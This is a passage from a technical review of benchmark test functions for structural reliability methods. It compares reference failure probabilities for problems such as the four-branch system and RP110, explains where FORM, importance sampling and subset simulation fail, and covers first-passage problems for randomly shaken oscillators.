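- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- x₁ − x₂ + k
- x₂ − x₁ + k

The four-branch function is used with two values of the constant k, 7/√2 and 6/√2. The Python library UQTestFuns offers both and uses 6/√2 by default, according to its documentation page *Four-branch Function*. OpenTURNS and the Munich group use 7/√2.

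The 45-degree rotation that solves RP22 works here too. With U = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and V = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the system fails when

|U| ≥ 3 + 0.2V² or |V| ≥ c,

where c is 3.5 for k = 7/√2 and 3 for k = 6/√2. The safe region is thus a strip between two straight lines, closed off at each end by a parabola. The four failure regions barely overlap, so their probabilities add up:

p ≈ 2 E[Φ(−3 − 0.2V²)] + 2Φ(−c).

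Summing the first average on a grid with spacing 0.5 gives 8.79 × 10⁻⁴ for each curved branch.

| Constant k | Each curved branch | Each straight branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/√2 | 8.79 × 10⁻⁴ (40% of total) | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ (10%) | 2.223 × 10⁻³ |
| 6/√2 | 8.79 × 10⁻⁴ (20% of total) | 1.350 × 10⁻³ (30%) | 4.457 × 10⁻³ |

OpenTURNS stores 2.2228 × 10⁻³ for its version, and the Munich group got 2.26 × 10⁻³ from a million random draws. For the other constant, UQTestFuns lists a simulated value of 4.460 × 10⁻³ from 100 million draws. Each value agrees with the calculation for its constant. However, if someone tests a method on the default UQTestFuns function and compares the result with the OpenTURNS reference, even a perfect method will appear to be wrong by a factor of two.

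The constant also changes how much a method underestimates the failure probability if it misses the straight branches. With 7/√2, a method that finds only the two curved branches captures 79% of the failure probability. With 6/√2, it captures 39%, because all four design points are at distance 3 from the origin and the straight branches, which do not bend away from it, contribute more probability than the curved ones.

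Methods that rely on a single design point find at most one branch. UQTestFuns lists results for k = 7/√2 from Waarts's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Structural reliability using Finite Element Analysis* (2000). The FORM value is 2.326 × 10⁻⁴, which equals Φ(−3.5). The search had converged on a straight branch, one of the two least likely, so the result was about a tenth of the failure probability. SORM gave 8.74 × 10⁻⁴, close to the probability of one curved branch. The thesis's "analytical" answer of 2.186 × 10⁻³ equals Φ(−2.85), so it appears to be a reliability index rounded to two decimals and converted back to a probability.

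In the OpenTURNS run, FORM, SORM and importance sampling all returned zero, probably because of symmetry. The two curved branches have equal values at the origin, so a slope measured by small steps to either side is zero and the search has no direction to follow. If the search reached one curved branch, importance sampling would typically report about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. An analyst might notice a zero but would probably miss the error in this estimate.

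Subset simulation does better because it starts with points all around the origin, and g falls towards each of the four branches. Its single run gave 1.92 × 10⁻³, which is 14% too low, but one run is not enough to tell whether the error is bias or ordinary scatter.

Moustapha and colleagues report no failure of importance sampling on their four-branch problem. But their reference probability of 3.85 × 10⁻⁴ is smaller than the combined probability of the two straight branches in either version of the function described here, so this result is not evidence about that function.

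### A hundred variables and the thin shell

In standard normal space the density is highest at the origin, but with many inputs almost no draws land near it. The density at distance r from the origin falls as exp(−r²/2), while the amount of space at that distance grows as r^(d−1). Their product peaks at r = √(d − 1). Vořechovský (2022) notes in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* that the distance of a random point from the origin has a chi distribution. For d = 100 its mean is 9.97 and its standard deviation only 0.71, so about 95% of draws lie between 8.6 and 11.4. The chance of landing within 5 of the origin is about 10⁻¹⁵. Nearly all the probability is in a thin shell, and a design point at distance 3 or 4 is much closer to the origin than this shell. The usual references on the consequences for importance sampling are Au and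 Beck (2003) and Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008).

On RP63, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.999997, but the true value is 3.79 × 10⁻⁴. At the origin g equals −4.5, so the most likely single point is a failure. The nearest point on the boundary is at X₁ = −4.5 with every other input at zero. Because the origin is on the failing side, FORM computes the failure probability as Φ(4.5). In a typical draw, however, the squares of the other 99 inputs add up to about 99, and the system then fails only if X₁ exceeds 5.4. Most failures happen when that sum is unusually low and X₁ is between 1 and 4.

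Importance sampling centred on the point found by FORM samples X₁ around −4.5, away from nearly all of these failures, and it estimated a failure probability of zero from 10,000 draws. Crude Monte Carlo found two failures with the same number of draws. Subset simulation gave an estimate of 3.52 × 10⁻⁴, 7% below the reference. Moustapha and colleagues also found that standard importance sampling cannot solve RP63, which they attribute to the problem's spherical shape in 99 of the 100 variables.

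High dimension alone does not cause the failure, though. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* says that the variance of importance sampling "explodes in high dimensions", which is too broad. On the plane, moving the sampling density to the design point shifts it in one direction and leaves the other d − 1 unchanged. In those directions the draws stay at the right distance from the origin. The weights depend on a single coordinate, and the method works as well with 1,000 inputs as with two.

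The trouble starts when the sampling density has the wrong spread. Suppose it has standard deviation σ instead of 1 in every direction. Each input that has no influence on failure then multiplies the mean squared weight by

σ²/√(2σ² − 1).

For σ = 1.2 this factor is 1.05, which hardly matters with two inputs. With 99 irrelevant inputs it compounds to 128, and the required sample size grows roughly in proportion. For σ = 1.5 it compounds to about 86 million. Draws with σ = 1.2 in 100 dimensions lie about 12 from the origin, outside the shell that contains most of the true distribution's probability. This is a serious problem for methods that estimate the spread from a few early samples, because their estimates can easily be off by 20%.

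### Finite element models

RP201 and RP213 are structural models with 21 and 13 standard normal inputs, respectively. The catalogue describes their functions as too complex to write out and refers readers to the code, so their reference failure probabilities have to come from a numerical method. For RP201, crude Monte Carlo would need about 95 million model runs to reach 1% relative error.

Some problems avoid this computation by replacing the structural model with a surrogate, a fast function fitted to the model's output. Examples are RP203, a geotechnical problem with a failure probability of 4.33 × 10⁻⁷, and RP301, a reinforced concrete beam. The reference value is then the failure probability of the surrogate, which may differ from that of the original model. It is suitable for testing an estimator but should not be quoted as the reliability of the actual structure.

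Moustapha and colleagues modelled a transmission tower of 172 bars for their benchmark and defined failure in two ways. In the first, which has 11 random inputs, the tower fails if its tip moves more than 7 centimetres, with probability 5.76 × 10⁻⁴. In the second, which has nine random inputs, it fails if the stress in any bar exceeds the yield stress, with probability 6.27 × 10⁻⁴. The second definition treats the tower as a series system of 172 components, represented by a single limit-state function.

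### Where the functions come from and who uses them

Researchers first used many of these functions to demonstrate a particular method. Waarts's thesis assessed directional adaptive response surface sampling, and rprepo lists the thesis as the source of the product function RP75. The catalogue takes six problems, including RP22, RP24, RP31 and RP33, from a 2011 paper in which Frank Grooteman proposed an adaptive form of directional importance sampling. Earlier, in 1993, Engelund and Rackwitz published a broader benchmark study of importance sampling techniques, and both rprepo and the Munich group trace the plane to it.

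Attributions of test functions are not always reliable. The Munich group attributes the four-branch system to Waarts, and OpenTURNS's *Using the Waarts four-branch serial system* cites page numbers in Waarts's thesis. UQTestFuns traces the system further back, to a 1994 paper by Katsuki and Frangopol that uses the constant 7/√2, and attributes the version with 6/√2 to Schueremans and Van Gemert in 2005.

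Most users now get the functions from software. UQTestFuns' *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis* lists 11 functions, of which eight have two inputs and none has more than eight, so the collection cannot be used to test methods in high dimension. The OpenTURNS module can run five methods on all its problems in a few seconds, counting correct digits and function evaluations, but most of its reference probabilities are known to only three digits. Moustapha and colleagues released their 20 problems and the code for their comparison with UQLab, a Matlab package for uncertainty calculations. The Munich group supplies Matlab and Python solvers with its six examples.

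Recent papers still use the simplest functions, such as the half-space in the 2026 analysis by Beh and colleagues, but some authors write their own. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, tested software that turns a written description of a structure into a reliability calculation. They wrote 20 new problems with 2 to 30 inputs and 11 types of distribution, and kept them separate from the examples used to train part of the system. Standard functions would have been a weaker test because their formulas and answers are widely available online.

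Reference values for new problems are less accurate. Jeon and colleagues used crude Monte Carlo for 18 problems and subset simulation for the other two, with relative errors between 2% and 5%. They used simulation even for the difference of two normal variables, where FORM is exact, and the reference still had an error of 3.9% after 41 million draws. Such references are accurate enough to expose large errors. For a bridge girder with correlated loads, the software selected FORM and reported a reliability index of 3.03, while the reference was 2.00, so it understated the failure probability by a factor of about 19.

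## Test functions on which subset simulation goes wrong

Subset simulation gave usable answers on the four-branch system and RP63, where importance sampling around a design point failed. Breitung looked for functions on which subset simulation fails, and described them in a 2017 preprint and a 2019 journal version, which added "Counterexamples" to the title. All the functions have two inputs, so a reader can draw them and see where the samples should go.

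The method's weakness is how it picks its seeds. At each level it keeps the 10% of points with the lowest g, so Breitung's 500 points per level gave 50 seeds. A part of the input space with no seeds will probably stay empty for the rest of the run, however much of the failure probability it contains.

### Slopes that lead the wrong way

RP110 is a series system of two components, each made of two straight pieces:

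- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, then 4 − u₁
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, then 0.5 − 0.1u₂

The system fails when u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5, so p = Φ(−4) + Φ(−5) = 3.20 × 10⁻⁵, apart from a negligible overlap. The first region holds 99% of it. But g₁ falls slowly at first and steeply only near failure, while g₂ does the opposite. The normal distribution function gives the ideal thresholds and what lies below them:

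| Probability of the set | Threshold on g | Points in the set | Share with high u₁ | Expected seeds there, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.685 | u₁ ≥ 1.65 or u₂ ≥ 1.62 | 49% | 25 |
| 10⁻² | 0.267 | u₁ ≥ 3.73 or u₂ ≥ 2.33 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.189 | u₁ ≥ 3.81 or u₂ ≥ 3.11 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.111 | u₁ ≥ 3.89 or u₂ ≥ 3.89 | 50% | 25 |
| 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ (failure) | 0 | u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5 | 99% | |

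Subset simulation can fail at the second threshold, where the region that contributes most to the failure probability should contain 0.5 seeds on average. If the points were independent, about 38% of runs would have at least one seed there. The true figure is lower because points in a Markov chain cluster. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran the standard method 100 times with these settings, and 23 runs reached that region. The 77 runs that missed it in effect estimated Φ(−5), or 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 110 times too low.

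The 23 successful runs tended to overestimate p. A single seed in the region is 2% of the 50 seeds, about twice the region's real share, and raises the estimate accordingly. The mean of all 100 estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which looks reasonable, but hardly any single estimate was near the true value. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* reports the same pattern in 10,000 runs at a level probability of 0.2. With 500 points per level, the mean was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, about 1% too high, although most runs grossly underestimated p.

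FORM works well here. At the origin, g₁ is the smaller component, so the search moves along u₁ and reaches the design point at u₁ = 4 in two steps. The resulting estimate, Φ(−4), is 0.9% too low.

### Rewriting one component

Breitung's next system fails when u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4, and again p = 3.20 × 10⁻⁵. With the components 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation gave about the right answer. Breitung then replaced 4 + u₂ by a logistic function,

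1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5,

which is zero at the same place and has the same sign everywhere. The set of failures is unchanged, but Breitung reports that the samples now moved towards u₁ = 5 and the estimate dropped to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, by a factor of about 110.

The formula printed in the preprint can't have produced that result. The logistic component never exceeds 0.5, while 5 − u₁ is around 5 for ordinary draws, so the logistic component is the minimum of the two unless u₁ exceeds 4.5. The points with the lowest g are therefore the ones with the lowest u₂, and they lead to the more likely region. Breitung probably ran a version with a different scale. If the logistic component is multiplied by 10, both components are close to 5 at the origin, and the first intermediate set becomes u₁ ≥ 1.29 or u₂ ≤ −3.04. The more likely region makes up 1.2% of this set, and 500 initial draws miss it 56%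 of the time.

So the argument holds even though the printed example doesn't. Subset simulation uses g only to rank points, so applying an increasing function to the whole of g doesn't change the ranking or the run. Applying one to a single component of g can change which of two points ranks lower, and so lead the samples to a different region.

Siu-Kui Au, one of the method's inventors, reached the same conclusion with Yang, Cao and colleagues in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (2017). They found that performance can be sensitive to the form of the components. Normalising the components removed the effect of different scales, but not of exponential forms. They propose a generalised algorithm that gives consistent results when a component is rewritten, as long as the rewriting preserves its failure set and the direction in which it increases.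 This remedies the problem for a system whose components the analyst can evaluate separately, but it does not obviously help when a computer model returns a single number.

Breitung contrasts this with FORM, whose reliability index depends only on the failure boundary. The search for that index, however, can also depend on the function away from the boundary. On the printed logistic function, the usual iteration starts at the origin and extends the tangent until it reaches zero. The slope at the origin is so small that the first step lands at u₂ = −745, where the function is flat and the search stalls. A more conservative step rule would avoid this.

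### Regions that drop out of the sample

The function g = 15 − |u₁u₂| has four failure regions, one in each quadrant, all equally likely. Breitung ran subset simulation on it 50 times:

| Regions found | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 9 |

The method does not keep the four groups of points equal in size. Each level redistributes the seeds partly by chance, and a group that receives no seeds is rarely repopulated, because a chain seldom jumps from one quadrant to another. Breitung inferred that the method might systematically underestimate p here and that combining several runs would not remove the bias.

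For this function, a run confined to one quadrant estimates the same conditional probabilities as a run covering all four, because by symmetry the fraction of points that cross the next threshold is the same in every quadrant. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* tested the function with the constant 12, for which p is 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. The mean estimate from 10,000 runs of standard subset simulation was 13% too high with 500 points per level and 2% too high with 4,000.

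Losing a region biases a run's estimate only if samples in that region would have crossed the later thresholds at a different rate from samples in the remaining regions, as on RP110. But 41 of the 50 four-region runs missed at least one way the structure can fail, so they are inadequate for an engineer who wants to know how it can fail.

### A hill in front of the failure region

The metaball function is harder. It is the sum of two smooth hills minus a constant:

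g = 30/(A² + 1) + 20/(B² + 1) − 5, where
A = 4(u₁ + 2)²/9 + u₂²/25 and B = (u₁ − 2.5)²/4 + (u₂ − 0.5)²/25.

The safe area surrounds the two hills. The design point is at about (−4.26, 0), on the far side of the higher hill from the origin. Numerical integration gives a failure probability of p ≈ 1.13 × 10⁻⁵, with about 98% of it in the failure region on the left. On the line from the origin to the design point, g rises from 8 to nearly 26 before falling to zero. About 2% of the initial samples land beyond the hilltop, but most of these have high values of g, so subset simulation discards them when it ranks the samples. The samples instead move along the valley between the hills, towards failure points more than 5 from the origin.

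Breitung shows one run, which went in the wrong direction. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, explain why the metaball function is harder than RP110. On RP110, some initial draws lie on a downhill path to the design point, so a fraction of runs succeed. On the metaball function, hardly any do. A run that misses the left-hand region can account for only about 2% of p.

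Another of Breitung's examples changes the distribution of one input instead of a slope. That input is standard normal up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond. The function's shape near the centre, where both inputs look normal, leads the samples along the other input's axis, but almost all the failure probability is in the heavy tail.

Au, one of the inventors of subset simulation, had already published a warning with Wang in their 2014 textbook on the method. Their "black swan" example shows samples that move in the right direction but may not spread widely enough to reach the failure region. They suggest plotting the estimated probability that g lies below each level and looking for a sudden bend. Breitung doubts that such curves reveal the other defects. On RP110 the curve does bend at g = 0.3, where the slope of g₂ changes, and a careful user might take this as a reason to look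 further. However, the bend comes from the region that the samples are following and does not reveal the one they have lost.

### More samples, repeated runs and separate populations

Breitung concedes that subset simulation can solve all these examples with enough samples, but objects that a user who does not know the answer cannot tell how many are enough, and that someone can always construct a harder function. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* provides the numbers for RP110. The method it proposes divides the plane into sectors, called bins, and sets a separate threshold in each, so that points in one direction cannot displace points in another. The table converts the root-mean-square error of log₁₀ p into a typical factor of error.

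| Points per level | Standard method | Two well-chosen bins | Two badly chosen bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 140 | 6 | 130 |
| 500 | 80 | 3 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The standard method is typically wrong by a factor of five, even with 4,000 points per level and about 29,000 function evaluations. Well-chosen bins help far more than extra points. The badly chosen pair of bins divides the plane at u₁ = 0, which loses the whole benefit because the main failure region shares a bin with half of the minor one. An engineer who knows the likely ways of failing can choose sensible bins. The default of one bin per quadrant needs 2ᵈ bins for d inputs, so it is impractical for more than a handful of inputs.

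Averaging repeated runs removes most of the error on RP110 but takes many function evaluations. With 500 points per level, the standard deviation of a single estimate is 2.9 times its mean. Reaching a relative error of 10% would therefore take about 840 runs and 3.8 million function evaluations, compared with 3.1 million for crude Monte Carlo.

The branching method of Kinnear and DiazDelaO divides the input space as it runs. It takes pairs of points from a level and evaluates g halfway between them. If the midpoint is farther from failure than both ends, the two points probably lie on opposite sides of a hill in g. The algorithm uses these results to group the points, divides the space between the groups and continues separately in each part. For a given budget, the method was more accurate than standard subset simulation on RP110, both in two dimensions and, by a smaller margin, with 48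 irrelevant inputs added. Some runs still missed the more likely failure region.

Niching importance sampling uses the same midpoint test to search for failure regions one after another. Each short search starts afresh and avoids areas that the test assigns to points already found. The method then fits a sampling density to all the regions found and estimates p by importance sampling. In Kinnear and DiazDelaO's demonstration, it reached all four failure regions of the metaball function, including the one behind the hill. This is the most convincing result on that example so far, but checking only the midpoint is crude and can miss a hill nearer to one of the two points. If the search misses a region, the importance sampling will probably miss it too.

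Kinnear and DiazDelaO mention three tools that other researchers have proposed in response: a scheme that gives more weight to lower-ranked seeds, Rashki's control variates, and a method by Wagner, Papaioannou, Straub and colleagues that fits surrogates in successive divisions of the input space.

### Whether a user could notice

Zuev considers it a strength of subset simulation that it needs only an input-output model. Breitung sees this as the root of the problem, because the output contains no information about directions the samples abandoned. The preprint recommends using the method only where an external method can verify the result, and favours analysing the failure boundary with FORM and SORM. The first recommendation is sound, but the second is weaker, given how badly a search for the design point did on RP89 and the four-branch system.

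The OpenTURNS documentation page *Subset sampling method* now warns users about the counterexamples and advises them to use what they know about the system's physical behaviour. Several practical checks are also available.

The simplest check is to repeat the run. On RP110 the estimates fall into two clusters more than a factor of 100 apart, too far to be ordinary scatter. But if 77% of runs miss the likelier region, there is a 27% chance that five runs will all miss it, and it takes 18 runs to bring that chance below 1%. On the metaball function, nearly all runs may give similar wrong estimates.

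A second check is to alter the problem in a way that should not affect the failure probability, such as rescaling one component, and see whether the estimate changes. Blandfort's dissertation suggests a similar check, in which a modified subset simulation alters the geometry of the limit state to verify the original result.

Crude Monte Carlo can also show that an estimate is far too low, and this takes many fewer draws than measuring p accurately. Suppose a run on RP110 returns 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. If that were right, 100,000 independent draws would contain a failure only 3% of the time. In fact, they contain 3.2 failures on average and at least one 96% of the time. The check takes about 20 times as much computation as the run it tests, which is practical for a formula but often not for a finite element model. For a true probability of 10⁻⁹, the check would take about three billion draws.

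## Vibrating structures that cross a threshold

An earthquake or a storm loads a structure for many seconds, and the structure fails if its response exceeds a limit at any moment during that time. Engineers call this a first-passage or first-excursion problem. It has thousands of random inputs and thousands of overlapping failure regions, features that caused difficulties on the test functions above. For a linear structure, however, the failure regions are so regular that a few dozen samples can give a good estimate.

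### A randomly shaken oscillator

The simplest structure is one mass on a spring with a damper. Its displacement X(t) obeys

Ẍ(t) + 2ηωẊ(t) + ω²X(t) = a(t),

where ω is the natural frequency in radians per second, η is the damping ratio and a(t) is the random acceleration. Kanjilal, Papaioannou and Straub (2020), in *Cross entropy-based importance sampling for first-passage probability estimation*, study such an oscillator with average values of ω = 2π, or one oscillation per second, and η = 0.05. It starts at rest, and white noise of intensity 1 m²/s³ shakes it for 20 seconds. White noise takes independent values at different times, so a computer can represent it by one standard normal variable ξₛ per time step. With steps of Δt = 0.01 seconds there are 2,001 of them, and the acceleration at step s is ξₛ/√Δt.

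A single unit kick makes a lightly damped oscillator ring as r(t) ≈ exp(−ηωt) sin(ωt)/ω. Because the system is linear, its displacement is the sum of its responses to all earlier kicks:

X(t_k) = √Δt × Σ r(t_k − tₛ) ξₛ, over all steps s up to k.

This is a weighted sum of independent normal variables. Write r_k for the vector of weights and σ_k for its length. Then X(t_k) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_k, and the inputs that push it past a limit b at step k form a half-space at distance b/σ_k from the origin, with probability

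P_k = Φ(−b/σ_k).

The oscillator fails if it exceeds the limit at any time step, so its failure region is the union of 2,001 half-spaces. In system reliability terms, the oscillator is a series system with one component per time step.

Suppose ω and η are fixed at their averages and the limit is 0.7 metres. After a few seconds σ_k levels off at 1/√(4ηω³) = 0.142 metres, so the limit is 4.93 standard deviations away and P_k is 4.1 × 10⁻⁷. The sum of P_k over all steps is about 6 × 10⁻⁴. The failure probability is only about 8 × 10⁻⁵, because an oscillator that exceeds the limit stays beyond it for about eight steps on average, and the sum counts each of those steps.

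Methods that rely on one design point do badly here. FORM at a single time step gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 190 times too low. The cosine of the angle between two half-spaces' directions equals the correlation between the displacements at the corresponding time steps. The directions for neighbouring steps are 3.6 degrees apart, but those for steps one full oscillation apart are separated by 43 degrees, so the design points are spread over many directions. Au and Beck (2001), in *First Excursion Probabilities for Linear Systems by Very Efficient Importance Sampling*, identified the union of these half-spaces as the source of the problem's complexity and built a sampling density from it.

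### Sampling from the union

Let S be the sum of all the P_k. Au and Beck's sampler works as follows.

1. Choose a time step k at random, with probability P_k/S.
2. Draw a standard normal vector ξ. Replace its component in the direction of r_k with a normal variable conditioned to exceed b/σ_k, and leave everything else alone. The resulting history of shaking is certain to exceed the limit at step k.
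3. Compute the whole response and count the number of steps, M, at which it exceeds the limit.
4. Record S/M. The average over many draws is the estimate.

The weight S/M follows from the sampling density. Given a crossing at step k, a history has density f(ξ)/P_k inside the half-space for that step and zero outside. Step k is chosen with probability P_k/S, which cancels P_k, so each half-space that contains ξ contributes f(ξ)/S. With M such half-spaces, the sampling density is f(ξ)M/S and the likelihood ratio is S/M. Every draw is a failure, so M is at least 1 and no weight can exceed S.

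This density differs from the zero-variance one, f(ξ)/p, only through the factor M. The relative variance of a single draw works out as

E[M] × E[1/M] − 1,

where both averages are over histories that fail. If all failing histories exceeded the limit for the same number of steps, one draw would give the exact answer. The failure probability does not appear in the formula, which explains why the method copes so well with rare events.

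For a high limit, the formula gives a rough estimate of the number of draws needed. The response near a high peak is close to a parabola, and the peak's excess over the limit is roughly exponential. The time spent beyond the limit is then proportional to the square root of an exponential variable, so E[M] × E[1/M] = π/2. The relative variance is therefore about 0.57, and about 57 draws give a 10% relative error and 5,700 give 1%. In the example above, crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.25 million and 125 million draws for the same errors. Shorter time steps increase S and M together, so they hardly affect this calculation.

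Having 2,001 inputs is not a problem because each draw changes the distribution in only one direction, as with the plane. Setting limits at both +b and −b only adds a second half-space for each step.

This makes the sampler a good source of reference probabilities for linear structures with fixed properties. It is unbiased for the discretised problem and needs no tuning or fitting. The remaining error comes from the time steps, since the displacement can peak between two of them. A curator can measure that error by halving the time step.

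### Counting crossings instead

Before fast computers, engineers approached the problem through the average rate at which the response crosses the limit. Rice's formula gives this rate, and for an oscillator that has been shaking for a long time in white noise it reduces to

ν = (ω/2π) exp(−b²/(2σ²)),

where σ is the levelled-off standard deviation. In the example ν is 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ per second. Allowing for the slow build-up from rest, the expected number of upward crossings in 20 seconds is 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, the source of the failure probability quoted above. If crossings were independent, their number would have a Poisson distribution and the failure probability would be

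p ≈ 1 − exp(−∫ν dt).

Crossings tend to come in clusters, though, because a lightly damped oscillator that has just made a large swing will probably make another. The integral of ν is the expected number of crossings, so it includes the later crossings in a cluster even though the oscillator has already failed at the first. It is therefore an upper bound on p for a system that starts below the limit.

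Crossings cluster only weakly when damping is substantial and the limit is high. With 5% damping, an oscillator at 4.93 standard deviations has about a 3% chance of being beyond that level again one oscillation later. With 1% damping and a limit of 3 standard deviations, the chance is about 30%, and the Poisson formula can overstate p considerably. Kanjilal and colleagues mention a correction for dependent crossings, but it was derived mainly for stationary responses concentrated around one frequency. They also mention solving the Kolmogorov equation numerically, which avoids sampling. This equation describes how the probability of each state changes with time. A grid can handle a single oscillator, which has only two state variables, displacement and velocity, but a ten-storey building would need a grid with 20 dimensions.

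### When the structure is uncertain too

Engineers rarely know a building's stiffness and damping exactly. In the full version of their example, Kanjilal and colleagues give ω and η lognormal distributions with standard deviations of 10% of the mean. The half-spaces then depend on ω and η, so the Au–Beck sampler applies only after both have been drawn.

Kanjilal and colleagues also draw these two parameters by importance sampling. They use the cross-entropy method, which fits a sampling density in stages to approximate the distribution of the parameters given failure. During the fitting, they use the Poisson formula, which is quick to compute, to estimate how likely failure is for each pair of values. The final estimate uses the Au–Beck sampler, so an error in the formula mainly reduces efficiency. The table gives their results with 500 samples per stage.

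| Limit, metres | Crude Monte Carlo, 10⁸ draws | Its relative error | Importance sampling, mean of 100 runs | Relative error of one run | Dynamic analyses per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.82 × 10⁻³ | 0.2% | 1.81 × 10⁻³ | 4.0% | 1,595 |
| 0.8 | 2.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6% | 2.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7% | 1,910 |
| 0.9 | 4.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 4.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8% | 2,045 |
| 1.1 | 9.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 10.5% | 7.80 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0% | 2,485 |

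At a limit of 0.7 metres, the failure probability is more than 20 times that of the oscillator with average properties. Most of the risk comes from oscillators that are softer than average. A natural frequency 10% below average makes the displacement's standard deviation 17% larger, which lowers the limit from 4.9 to 4.2 standard deviations.

In the last row the two methods differ by 14%. Kanjilal and colleagues suggest that noise in the reference may be the cause. This is plausible because crude Monte Carlo produced only about 90 failures, while the mean of 100 importance sampling runs has a sampling error of about 0.4%. In the second row the importance sampling mean is 2% below the reference, or about three standard errors, which suggests a small bias. A fitted density that is slightly too narrow could cause such a bias, because it would rarely sample the most dangerous structures. An error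 of 2% would be a problem if the method were used to compute a reference, though it hardly matters to an engineer.

### Structures that yield

Real structures do not stay linear under violent shaking. The Duffing oscillator, the simplest nonlinear model, replaces the spring force ω²X with ω²(X + εX³), so for positive ε the spring stiffens as it stretches. In a hysteretic oscillator the force also depends on past movement, as when a steel frame bends and does not spring all the way back. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, use the common Bouc–Wen model:

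mẍ + cẋ + k[αx + (1 − α)x_y z] = force,

ż = (ẋ − 0.5|ẋ||z|²z − 0.5ẋ|z|³)/x_y.

Here m, c and k are the mass, damping and stiffness, x_y is the displacement at which the structure yields, and α is the share of the stiffness that remains after yielding, here 10%. At first, z follows the displacement. When z reaches 1 during a forward movement, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes zero and the part of the resisting force that depends on z stops growing.

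The displacement of such a system is no longer a weighted sum of the inputs. Each time step still has its own failure region, but the region's boundary is curved. The region's probability is unknown and there is no direct way to sample from it, so the Au–Beck sampler, which needs both the probability and the samples, does not work here.

Bucher and Macke (2002) point out in *Time-variant reliability* that exact solutions for certain nonlinear systems give only the long-run distribution of the response, and that no exact first-passage solutions are known. For example, the long-run displacement of a Duffing oscillator in white noise has a density proportional to exp(−(x²/2 + εx⁴/4)/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the linear oscillator's displacement. One can calculate an exact long-run crossing rate from this, but not the probability of at least one crossing in the first 20 seconds.

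Reference probabilities for nonlinear oscillators therefore come from long simulations. Gao and Karniadakis used 10¹⁰ crude Monte Carlo draws, enough for a 1% relative error at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. To make this many draws feasible, they greatly simplified the problem. Their oscillator fails only if its displacement exceeds the limit at exactly 8 seconds, so this is not a first-passage problem. The load has ten random variables and consists of five waves whose frequencies are all multiples of 3π radians per second. It therefore repeats every two-thirds of a second, 12 times before the displacement is checked, and has little in common with an earthquake. The example is a reasonable test of an estimator on a nonlinear function with ten inputs, but success on it is weak evidence that the estimator will work on load histories described by thousands of variables.

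### The Innsbruck benchmark

In the early 2000s several groups proposed sampling methods for problems with very many variables. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) showed that procedures that work well in low dimensions may become impractical in high ones, although some Monte Carlo methods can cope. In the same year Gerhart Schuëller and Helmut Pradlwarter's institute at the University of Innsbruck proposed a common benchmark. Their conference paper, *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* (2005), describes three problems with large numbers of random variables. The problems cover linear and nonlinear systems in which the materials, the loads or both are uncertain. Schuëller and Pradlwarter's overview, *Benchmark study on reliability estimation in higher dimensions of structural systems* (2007),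 appeared in *Structural Safety* with papers by the participants, including one on an embankment dam.

Problem 2 is a first-passage problem. Kanjilal and colleagues describe a linear ten-storey building in which each storey has a mean mass of 10 tonnes. Random ground motion, represented by 4,001 normal variables, shakes the building for 20 seconds in steps of 0.005 seconds. The motion builds for two seconds, stays strong until the tenth second and then dies away. In the harder version, the mass, stiffness and damping of every storey are also random, with standard deviations of 10% of the mean, which adds 30 variables. The building fails if a chosen response, such as the displacement of the first floor or the drift between the top two floors, exceeds its limit at any time.

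Au, Ching and Beck (2006) tested three forms of subset simulation in *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*. The original form uses Markov chains and applies to all three benchmark problems. The second uses splitting, which takes a history that has reached an intermediate threshold, keeps the shaking up to that moment and draws a new continuation. This avoids the Markov chain's rejected candidates, but works only for structures with fixed properties. The third combines the first two and also handles structures with uncertain properties. All three were effective in high dimensions, and using knowledge of the system saved some computation.

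Katafygiotis and Cheung (2007), in *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method*, entered two methods in the benchmark and found both efficient. Spherical subset simulation divides the failure region into parts, estimates the probability of each as a product of larger factors, and adds the results. The auxiliary domain method, intended for nonlinear structures, explores the failure region with a Markov chain and builds a union of half-spaces that resembles it. It then samples directly from that union and uses a modified subset simulation to move from there to the real failure region. With a well-chosen union, this can take fewer steps than starting from ordinary draws, but the method requires a structure with fixed properties.

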